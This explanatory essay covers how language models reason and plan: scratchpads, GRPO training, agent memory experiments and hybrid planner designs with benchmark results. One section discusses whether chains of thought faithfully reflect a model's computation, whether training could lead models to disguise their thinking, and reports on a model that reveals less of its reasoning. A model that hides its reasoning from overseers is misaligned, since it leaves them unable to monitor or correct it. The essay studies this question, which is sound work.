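In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", and found that this improved accuracy on multi-step arithmetic where direct answers failed. They argued, in a passage Kurtulush quotes, that a model answering directly "cannot adapt the amount of compute" to the problem. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that a large model would write out its reasoning without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples that did the same. Other researchers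 soon found that an instruction such as "think step by step" often worked too.

The weakness of prompted chains was that the model wrote the kind of reasoning that appears in its training text, whether or not it led to the right answer. One remedy was to generate many solutions and take the most common answer. According to Noam Brown's lecture, this raised the score of Google's Minerva on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before a hundred samples. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the most common answer will be wrong.

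The larger change came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, which led to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 soon after. One widely used version, called GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of complete attempts at one question. For R1-Zero, an early version of R1, DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it 1 for right or 0 for wrong.
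3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. Training makes every token in the attempts with positive scores more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack without anyone labelling the good steps. Suppose that in one attempt at the Chicago trip, the model adds up $1,440, writes "that is over the limit, try a cheaper room", and arrives at a valid plan. In another attempt, it reaches the same total and goes straight on to the itinerary. Only the first attempt is rewarded, so the model becomes more likely to write such a correction in similar situations. An LLM can't erase what it has written, so this is the only way it can backtrack. The training text already contains some examples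 of people correcting themselves, and reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common if it leads to reward. Chains also get longer, and during the training of R1-Zero, response length and accuracy rose together.

The same arithmetic suggests why the last few errors are hard to remove. If all 16 attempts succeed, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question will get all 16 attempts right in about 85% of groups. When one attempt fails and the other 15 succeed, the method penalises the failure heavily, but developers have to pay for many uninformative attempts to find it. It is often cheaper to move on to harder questions, which improves the model's ability more than its reliability on easy questions.

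### Trick questions in 2023 and since

If the lilies on a lake double in number every day and cover it completely in ten days, when do they cover half of it? The answer is nine days, but many people say five. Psychologists use such puzzles because a wrong answer comes to mind immediately and takes some effort to reject. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) describes a study in which Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave puzzles like this to ten generations of OpenAI models. Fewer than 40% of the human participants got them right.

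GPT-3 solved under 5% of the puzzles and never wrote out any steps. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, it always wrote out steps, and its score rose to about 30%. The share of intuitive mistakes fell from about 80% to 25%, so many of the remaining errors were failed attempts at algebra. GPT-4 solved nearly 80% with written steps. But ChatGPT beat the human participants even when the researchers stopped it from reasoning in writing. Some of the improvement therefore came from better answers without written steps, perhaps because the newer models were trained on more puzzles of this type.

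In 2023 people had to ask a model to write out its steps, but reasoning models now do so unprompted. Well-known puzzles have lost most of their value as tests because their solutions are all over the internet, so newer tests try to use unfamiliar tasks. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. But a model can score highly without using the intended method. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues found that reasoning models solved some visual analogy puzzles with "surface-level" shortcuts, which might not work on new puzzles.

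### Whether the writing produces the answer

If a model does its deliberate reasoning in the scratchpad, the text there should affect its answer. Several findings described in Quanta Magazine cast doubt on this. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of reasoning. Another team found that 30–60% of the steps written by openly available reasoning models had almost no influence on their answers to mathematics questions.

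He and colleagues tested the objection by letting four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, changing the text, and then forcing an immediate answer. When they replaced the chain with filler, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a harder competition fell by 82. Putting the sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but scrambling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the whole chain.

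These results show that the models read their answers from the text, but they are weaker evidence that each step contributes to the answer. Deleting a chain removes the stated answer along with the reasoning. When the researchers kept only the first half of the chain on the harder competition, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the answers right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of the half-chains. Theory supplies some of the missing evidence. On a problem like the cups, where a single pass can do no better than guess, the steps must carry out the calculation because nothing else in the system can. Dots don't help there, because their content is fixed in advance and they only add calculations done in parallel. For ordinary mathematics problems, nobody knows how much a single pass could do.

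Even when a model relies on its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain may not mean what it appears to mean. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require the chain to be honest or readable. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so a model may produce words that help it reach that answer without describing the calculation, much as a student's scribbles can help the student but mislead a teacher. Researchers disagree about how training affects this. According to 新智元's *RSI真的来了*, a Chinese account of Pachocki's essay, he reasons that a model has no direct incentive to disguise its thoughts as long as training doesn't judge the chain itself. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models a reason to write faithful chains either. Both can be right, in which case readable reasoning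 is a fortunate by-product that a change in training could remove.

Models may also come to do less of their thinking in writing. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra reveals less of its thinking because of a new technique called recurrent depth, which runs the text through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. The Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) reports Pachocki's reply that the depth of calculation in Astra is less than twice that of GPT-4. If so, a pass is still short, and long calculations must still go through the text. He and colleagues add that a fixed number of loops raises the limit without removing it. But 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a critical response to Pachocki's essay, reports that he conceded that models with stronger pretraining can think well without writing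 anything down.

None of this matters to a traveller who only wants an itinerary and gets a valid one, but it matters to anyone who hopes to catch errors by reading the reasoning. It also affects how far we can trust a good record, since a method that works for the wrong reasons may stop working when conditions change. Outsiders can't inspect the best models closely, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two mathematicians had rewritten with the help of another model.

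### How far the trained skill carries

Kambhampati doubts that reasoning models learn general procedures. His working hypothesis is that they perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, writing out steps makes a model more likely to produce a solution resembling those it trained on, much as muttering to oneself can jog one's memory. That would explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks supply abundant training signals. It also implies that models will fail when a task needs more steps than their training covered. In 2025, Apple researchers reported such a collapse on puzzles with simple rules. Bubeck says those results are wrong, attributes them to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and says that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem.

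The unit distance result counts against a simple version of the retrieval hypothesis, because nobody had written down a solution for the model to retrieve. Kambhampati can reply that the model assembled one from familiar pieces, but mathematicians often do the same. The Qwen3-32B experiment fits his account better, although that model is far from the strongest. Neither result measures how often a current model will carry out a simple procedure correctly in an unfamiliar setting, which users need to know. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google says "you want an AI system to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls that reasoning.

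Training is even harder when nobody can easily check the answer. A program can easily verify that the Chicago trip costs less than $1,400, but not that the couple would enjoy it or that a customer who wrote an ambiguous message wanted a refund. For tasks that are hard to check, developers have to rely on fallible judges. The case for the scratchpad is strongest for work that resembles mathematics, and it relies on the hope that habits such as double-checking will carry over to other work.

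Some of the people who built these systems don't think they will generalise far enough. Jerry Tworek was one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning and saw it as the last missing piece after GPT-4. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he now says that it hasn't led to artificial general intelligence, and he has left OpenAI to work on a new architecture. Noam Brown seems to hold a middle position. According to saanyaojha's *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, Brown thought in late 2025 that current methods were enough for an enormous economic impact, but that general intelligence would take further breakthroughs, probably within five to twenty years.

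## The case that memory is the missing part

A scratchpad normally disappears when the task ends. An agent that misreads a fare rule on Monday may misread it the same way on Thursday, even after a manager points out the mistake. Some people who use and build these systems think this lack of lasting memory, more than weak reasoning, is why models don't make dependable workers.

The best-known advocate is Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rates the models five out of ten at this work and accepts that they may start out better than an average person. But his human editors became very good by noticing small things and adjusting, while the models' improvements did not last. If he rewrote a bad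 paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better, but the lesson was lost by the end of the session. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means acquiring knowledge and skill from experience after training ends.

The argument is strongest for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. If an airline has an odd rule that affects one booking in twenty, a new clerk and a model may both get it wrong at first. Once a colleague explains the rule, the clerk may never make that mistake again. A model without memory will make it about fifty times in the next thousand bookings, because the rule isn't in its training data. Most jobs involve many such facts. Memory helps with mistakes that follow a pattern, but it helps less with an occasional slip in copying a date, because there is little to remember except to check dates.

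Others have founded companies on similar ideas. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed started Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep revising its approximations. Dan Biderman of the start-up Engram takes a milder position in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. He says people should keep taking notes, but they also return to work the next day with new intuition about where to look, while current systems mostly have only the notes.

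### Weights, context and outside stores

A model can store information in its weights, in its current context or in an external store. The weights affect everything the model does, and using the information in them requires no lookup, but they normally stay fixed after training.

Models learn quickly from their context, as Patel found with his paragraphs, but storing that context takes up a lot of space. For each token, a transformer keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. Training on 15 trillion tokens produced 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token as the weights do. A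 context of a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself.

Memory stored outside the model is cheap and can be very large, and people can read and correct it. But it affects an answer only if the model finds the right record and loads it into the context.

### How the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to let the model keep notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the company's work on this, and 机器之心 gives a detailed account of the experiments. One of them used CL-Bench, a test of whether agents learn from earlier tasks:

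1. Claude starts a new session with a question about a database and a folder of notes from earlier sessions.
2. It queries the database and answers.
3. The test software gives it the correct answer.
4. It writes a note to help with later questions.

To write a useful note after a wrong answer, a model has to guess what went wrong, test the guess and turn the result into a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered, untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to do all three steps, and most of its notes included a rule and how it had confirmed the rule.

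Compaction deals with a single task that outgrows the context window. When the window is nearly full, a model summarises the older part, and the harness replaces that part with the summary but keeps the latest exchanges word for word. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) regards compaction as another way of writing to memory. Compaction's weakness is that the model must choose what to leave out before it knows what the rest of the task will need. Patel complains that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

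A recursive language model never loads the full text into one context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, introduced the design. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 50,000 customer messages ask for a refund:

1. The harness stores the messages as a variable in a Python session. It tells the main model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to read parts of it.
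2. The model writes a program that cuts the text into batches and calls a language model on each one, asking which messages request a refund.
3. The program saves the replies in other variables. If it prints anything, only a short extract goes into the main model's context.
4. The main model writes more code if it needs to, and stores the final answer in a variable that the harness returns.

Each call reads only one batch, and ordinary code does the counting, so this is partly a hybrid system.

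Other researchers change the network itself so that it can store information while running. Infini-attention, a 2024 design that Zhang and colleagues cite, reads text in segments. It applies normal attention within each segment, adds a compressed record of the segment to a fixed-size memory, and retrieves information from that memory when it reads later segments. As the text gets longer, more information has to share the same space.

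Patel wants lessons to go back into the weights, and one method he discusses is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context is the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student. The student attempts a real task, and for each token it writes, training compares the probabilities the two assign and moves the student's closer to the teacher's. This needs no answer key, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. But once the student has made a serious mistake, the teacher's feedback on the rest of the attempt is of little use. Weight updates also need a lot of data. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code edits, does learn while in use, but it has the same objective across more than 400 million requests a day, which provide far more data than one customer's week of work.

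### What a model with a memory can compute

If an LLM always picks the most likely token and can read only a fixed number of tokens, it can distinguish only finitely many inputs. This makes it a finite automaton, which can't run every algorithm on inputs of every size. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that an outside memory removes this limit. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a simple store of named values. In each cycle, a short program fetches the next prompt from the store, fills in any values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The program then searches the reply for values to save, including the name of the next prompt.

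Without changing the model's weights, Schuurmans used this loop to imitate a small Turing machine that can run any computer program written on its tape in the right form. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. When it is in state A and reads a 1, for example, it leaves the 1 in place, moves one square to the right and stays in A. When it reads a 0, it also moves right but changes to state B. He wrote one prompt for each state, and each prompt is combined with one of the two symbols, so the model never receives more than 30 different prompts, and he could check its replies to all of them. If those replies are correct, each cycle of the loop matches one step of the machine for as long as the computation runs.

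This doesn't make an agent reliable, because the proof relies on perfect replies to a short list of prompts. An agent at work constantly meets new prompts, and nobody can check its replies to them in advance. If each step went right 99.99% of the time, a computation of 10,000 steps would finish without an error only 37% of the time. Schuurmans also wrote the program himself, while an agent usually has to find its own method, and being able to run any program doesn't ensure that it finds a good one.

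Outside memory isn't strictly necessary for universality. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) concludes that a model can be universal when it only writes and rereads its own text, which agrees with the theorems about scratchpads. The paper also calls the 2023 result weaker because it needs outside software to connect the model to its memory, but grants that such additions "undoubtedly have practical benefits". The case for outside memory therefore depends on how much it helps in practice.

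### Accuracy as the context grows

Models often get worse as their input gets longer, even when the text fits in the context window, a problem researchers call context rot. Zhang and colleagues measured it with GPT-5, a 2025 model whose window holds 272,000 tokens, on inputs from about 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5 did well when it had to find one phrase in unrelated text. Its accuracy fell as inputs grew on OOLONG, a test where it had to classify nearly every line and tally the results, and fell even faster when the answer depended on nearly every pair of lines.

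Some of this decline may have little to do with forgetting. Doubling the text doubles the number of lines to classify and roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare, and a person would also make more errors on the longer job. Still, the size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how much text the model can use well.

The researchers then compared ways of handling long inputs. The scores below are percentages for systems built on GPT-5. The score for pairs combines the share of correct pairs the system found with the share of its answers that were correct.

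| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | Tallying lines (131,000) | Comparing pairs of lines (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |

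On the first two tasks, an agent that could search a file did slightly better than the recursive model. The recursive calls helped most on the other two, tallying and pairs, where almost all the text matters. Without those calls, the same design scored 36% on tallying and 43.9% on pairs. The researchers used the much cheaper GPT-5-nano to write the summaries for compaction, which might have done better with a stronger model.

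Recursion can also lower accuracy. With two levels of calls instead of one, the open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the tallying task fell from 48% to 26%, below the 36% it scored alone. It often made syntax errors in its programs, and the extra calls repeated them. On a test of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut its mathematics score from 26% to 5.6%. No version with GPT-5 got more than 58% of the tallies right, which is too low for most clerical work.

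### Agents with and without notes

On CL-Bench, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved clearly when Anthropic told them only that they had a folder for notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering. Its score nearly doubled when the researchers told it to read them first and to test its guesses. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for what seems to be the same experiment. Stronger models did better with less direction, and a rule to record only failures removed most of the benefit of notes for both Opus models.

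Anthropic also had models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, including one for each battle and each item it picked up, and had won one badge. The much newer Fable 5 had written nine files and an index, and had won four badges. It left out anything the screen would show anyway, such as its money and position, and kept plans and rules that it had tested. The models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the notes. But managing its files did slow Sonnet 3.7 down. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without making a move in the game.

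A third experiment kept the model the same. Anthropic gave agents running Opus 5 about 350,000 documents from a software company it had bought, and had them write a wiki, a set of linked summary pages, over 128 sessions. On 25 questions about the documents, Claude met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the wiki alone and 61% with both. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which needed facts from several files, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search. The wiki didn't noticeably help when a single document contained the answer. Both question sets are small, but the pattern makes sense because a summary that links several sources saves Claude from repeating the same work with each search.

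Kumar doubts that agents need such structures. He reports that agents that can search the raw log of their past actions match or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that reorganising the log in advance doesn't help strong models. The raw log keeps every detail, and the agent can decide what matters once it knows the question. Kumar was writing for Hatchery, an AI company, so he may have an interest in the result. But the developer theahura (2026), whose own company built a product for searching past sessions, found in *Agentics* that letting agents search their old transcripts had "zero performance benefit" on software tasks, as long as they had other sources of context. Code may be a special case, since much of what earlier sessions achieved is already in the files.

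### Mistakes that memory adds

A wrong note can turn an occasional error into a permanent one. In *Pokémon*, the player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east, and a one-way ledge near the western entrance drops back to the road below. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but wrote down that it was on the east side of the mountain, when it was on the west. It then recorded the crossing as finished, fell off the ledge three times, and never reached the next city. A fresh attempt without the note might also have failed, but every attempt that trusted the note would start with the same false belief.

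Anthropic's remedy is an offline review, which it calls dreaming, in which Claude rewrites its notes after comparing them with the session logs. Claude found the false location this way, and with the corrected notes it crossed the mountain and reached the city. But the review can correct only errors that show up in the logs. If an airline changes a fare rule after the session, the note will still match the log, but both will be out of date.

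*Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study of how agents perform when facts change. After the change, an agent that kept adding to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Letting the newest entry replace the old one left the score at 0.21.

An agent can't use a correct note it doesn't see. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically loaded only six entries before each task. The right rule appeared on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, or 26%. At that rate, an agent that solves half its puzzles unaided and all of them with the right rule in view would solve 63%. Loading everything has a drawback too. The model in Claude Code follows long instruction files less closely, according to its documentation, and the program loads at most the first 200 lines or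 25 kilobytes of its main memory file.

Agents that share a memory store can erase each other's work. In a test on company contracts, Anthropic's agents all wrote to one table of terms and overwrote some of the entries. A report based on that table contained only 41 of 57 required facts. According to Lorica, the agents captured all 57 after a redesign in which each contract had its own page, with its terms quoted word for word.

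### Whether longer contexts make memory unnecessary

Patel himself gives the main reply. Laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a model that learns very well within a session. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, so if six months of work fitted in the context, the model could learn the job there without any change to its weights. Models do need far more examples than people during training, but developers can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions.

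Anthropic's results give this reply some support. The newest models it tested on CL-Bench, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, scored about the same as Opus 5 with notes. They scored slightly better than it without notes, so notes helped them a little less. Newer models also need less help to use notes well. Sonnet 5 began by reading its notes nine times out of ten without being told to. If these trends continue, a plain folder and a search tool may be all the special memory a model needs.

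Patel's first objection is the size of the key-value cache, although he mentions designs that shrink it and doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. His second is that skill in short tasks may not carry over to long ones. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told him that models may get worse at long contexts if developers trained them on shorter ones. That could equally mean that more training on long contexts would fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues found some transfer from short tasks to long ones in a small model that worked recursively. Practice at finding two items in texts of 64,000 tokens also improved its results at finding eight in texts of a million tokens.

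The deeper disagreement is about what a model can learn from written notes. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, writing down what went wrong, and giving those notes to the next student. The analogy fits learning a writer's style or what an audience likes. It is less convincing for a fare rule or the layout of a database, which people also learn from manuals. The CL-Bench results show that models can pass on such lessons in writing.

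Training can improve a model's performance beyond what notes alone provide. Engineers at Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to teach them which notes to read and when to go back to the original documents. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, according to *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). Lorica describes an experiment in which a 9-billion-parameter model learned from a stronger model's guidance while two users shared it. Its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%, though part of that gain came from learning to operate the agent software rather than learning about the puzzles.

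In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he said he expected labs to release early versions of this ability much sooner, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

If weights change on the job, reliability will become harder to measure. As Lorica points out, people can inspect a note, correct it or restore an earlier version more easily than they can undo what a network has learned. An update to the weights can also affect tasks unrelated to the lesson. Testers who had shown a low error rate over hundreds of tasks would have to start again after each update. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new learning, is "totally curable".

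## The case for a separate deliberate system

A model with a scratchpad and good notes still decides when its own plan is finished. If it misses a fare rule while writing the plan, it may miss the rule again when it rereads the plan. Some researchers conclude that a language model should supply only quick guesses, and that a different kind of system should plan, check or control. Ordinary software already does parts of this work, such as adding up hotel bills, without error.

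### Four versions of the argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids the longest. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he described a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers. Its training numbers were all even, so they ended in 0, and when he gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. A person who sees the same examples assumes that the output equals the input for any number, which is a rule about a variable. The network had learned only how each digit usually behaved. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus called for systems that combine neural networks with operations on symbols, a large store of explicit knowledge, and an internal model of the situation that the system can reason about. Transformers can copy unfamiliar text, so they don't have exactly the same fault. But Qwen3-32B's trouble with the rotation problem, where it only had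 to look up one entry after another, is the kind of failure he would expect.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who regards LLMs as approximate retrievers, divides planning into knowing which actions exist and what each requires, and assembling those actions so that no step interferes with another. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues grant that LLMs contain a great deal of knowledge about actions. They think people mistake this knowledge for planning because a general plan, such as one for a wedding, can read well when nobody has to carry it out. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked when executed. They therefore propose using the LLM to generate ideas and outside programs, called critics, to approve or reject each plan.

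Francesca Rossi of IBM wants a separate controller that decides how much thought to give each problem. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an interview on IBM's own site, she says "the fast solver would always go first" and the system would stop there if the answer was plausible and little was at stake. She adds that a company could change the controller's rules, or use different ones in different countries, without retraining the model.

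Ron Sun of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute bases his argument on psychology. Since the 1990s he has developed Clarion, a cognitive architecture, or computer model of how the parts of a mind fit together. Each part of Clarion has an implicit level made of neural networks and an explicit level made of rules. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs? Or Vice Versa?* (2024), Sun argues that LLMs mostly capture human intuition and could serve as the implicit level. The paper doesn't measure how reliable this design would be.

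The four would build different planners for the couple going to Chicago. Rossi's system would call a slow solver only if the quick itinerary looked doubtful. In Clarion, intuition and rules would both contribute from the start, and successful habits could turn into new rules. Kambhampati's system could do without a slow solver, because the LLM would keep proposing itineraries until one passed all the critics' checks. Marcus would have the system keep an explicit record of the trip, including where each person is and how much money is left, and reason from that. Only Rossi's and Kambhampati's designs have test results that allow a comparison with an LLM alone.

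### SOFAI: a controller between two solvers

Rossi and her colleagues call their design SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes how it handles a problem:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer and states its confidence.
2. The controller decides whether the answer is good enough. It considers the answer itself, the stated confidence, the fast solver's record and a quality threshold that the designers set.
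3. If the answer passes, or if there is no time for a slow solver, the controller accepts it.
4. If the answer fails and the task needs a fully correct solution, the controller calls a slow solver.
5. If a partly correct answer would do, the controller first compares the expected improvement with the cost. In one version, the cost is the slow solver's average time per decision divided by the time left, multiplied by an adjustable factor.

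Between problems, the controller can replay old cases with the slow solver alone. If the slow solver would have done better, the controller calls it more often in future. The researchers tested this without a language model, on an agent that had to cross a grid with hidden penalties. The agent relied mainly on the fast solver after about 150 attempts. On average, it collected fewer penalties than either solver alone and took less than half as long as the slow solver, although the slow solver found shorter paths.

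A second experiment did use a language model. The fast solver was Plansformer, a small LLM that the researchers had trained on planning problems. The slow solvers were two classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions. One was Fast Downward, set up to look for short plans, and the other was LPG, which accepts longer ones. The test had 100 problems in each of six domains, such as stacking blocks or running a ferry, with a limit of 60 seconds per solver. The controller could simulate each plan to see whether it reached every goal, so it didn't need to rely on Plansformer's confidence.

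| System | Average time (seconds) | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.2 | 71% | 68% |
| Fast Downward alone | 17.1 | 76% | 76% |
| LPG alone | 0.7 | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.7 | 84% | 81% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 | 100% | 76% |

Both hybrids beat the language model alone. But LPG alone found a valid plan for every problem in about a quarter of the time SOFAI took with LPG, so the only benefit of adding the language model was shorter plans. SOFAI with Fast Downward solved more problems than either Fast Downward or the language model alone, because the two failed on different problems. Fast Downward's own score depends heavily on its settings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) let it return any valid plan, and it solved 600 small block-stacking problems in 0.12 seconds each.

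A newer version replaces the classical planner with a reasoning model. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used IBM's Granite 3.3 as the fast solver and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 as the slow one, each with 8 billion parameters. A checker listed the fast model's errors, and the fast model could try again up to 15 times before the controller called the reasoning model. One task was to colour a network of 25 points so that no two linked points shared a colour. The system solved 42% of these problems, compared with 2% for the reasoning model alone. It also repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, while the reasoning model alone repaired 37% and 40%.

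The reasoning model had one attempt and no feedback, so these results are better evidence about the checker than about when to think slowly. In the programming test, the checker ran hidden tests and could reveal the correct output for a case that the program had failed. Most programmers don't have that information when they face a new bug. The 2% also came from a small model. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had found that OpenAI's o1-preview, working by itself, could solve 64% of colouring problems with 20 points.

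### LLM-Modulo: one plan through the loop

Kambhampati's design, LLM-Modulo, depends on sound critics, which never approve a plan that breaks the condition they check. If every critic is sound, any plan the system returns meets all the conditions. The system returns a plan only if the LLM generates a valid one.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which a visitor to San Francisco wants to see as many of four friends as possible. The visitor reaches Fisherman's Wharf at 9:00. Ashley will be in Golden Gate Park from 9:30 and wants to meet for 75 minutes, and Robert will be in Union Square from 11:45. Barbara and Ronald are free in the afternoon in other parts of the city.

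1. A program puts the request, the travel times and five solved examples into a prompt.
2. The LLM proposes a schedule. The visitor arrives at the park at 9:25, sees Ashley until 10:40, gets to Union Square at 11:02, waits for Robert, and sees Barbara and Ronald after that.
3. A format critic checks that the other programs can read the schedule.
4. Another critic goes through it step by step and compares each meeting with the friends' hours. It rejects the meeting with Ashley, which starts five minutes before she arrives.
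5. A controller combines the request, the rejected schedule and the error message into a new prompt, and the LLM tries again.
6. The loop ends when every critic approves, or after ten rounds without an approved plan.

This schedule is easy to repair. The visitor can wait five minutes for Ashley, leave at 10:45 and reach Union Square at 11:07, still well before Robert. Nothing later has to change. The error message identifies the faulty step but doesn't mention the five minutes, so the LLM has to work out the reason.

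Gundawar and colleagues compared this loop with a single answer from the same model. The two systems below were among the best available in 2024.

| Task | Problems | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips from the TravelPlanner benchmark | 180 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Tours of 3–10 cities | 1,600 | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
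| Meeting friends across a city | 1,000 | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 1,000 | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

When a sound critic picks out the good attempts, what matters to the user is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. But looping the model with a critic can't help much if the model almost never writes a valid plan. On 200 tours of ten cities, the loop raised GPT-4o from no correct plans to six, and Claude from eight to 15.

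The content of the feedback also mattered. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse at finding a meeting time when the critic's feedback only marked a time as unworkable than when it included a reason. One reason helped about as much as the full list. On one TravelPlanner trip, GPT-4o-mini planned three days in Myrtle Beach in a room that required a longer stay. Nothing prevented a model from choosing such a room again in the next round. When the researchers deleted rejected rooms from the data, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36%.

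### Reasoning models in the loop and on their own

In October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview, an early reasoning model, into the same kind of loop. They used their hardest problems and stopped after four to ten rounds, depending on the task. The tasks included Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid.

| Problems | o1-preview alone | With critics | Cost of the whole set, alone and with critics |
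|---|---|---|---|
| 110 in Blocksworld, with 6–20 blocks | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52, $139 |
| 55 in Sokoban, with 1–4 boxes | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43, $203 |
| 50 networks of 20 points to colour | 64% | 94% | $27, $56 |
| 180 TravelPlanner trips | 10% | 65% | $68, $432 |
| 200 tours of ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131, $535 |

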